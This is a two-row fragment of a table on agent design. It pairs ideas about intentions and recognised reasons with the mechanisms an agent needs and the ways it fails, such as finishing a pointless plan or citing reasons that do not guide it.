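| Intentions matter separately | Goals, and a policy for when to reconsider plans | It finishes a plan that has lost its point, or spends its time replanning |
| Recognised reasons can move an agent | A way to notice relevant facts, and rules or training that connect them to action | It misses a reason, learns a bad one, or cites reasons that don't guide it |
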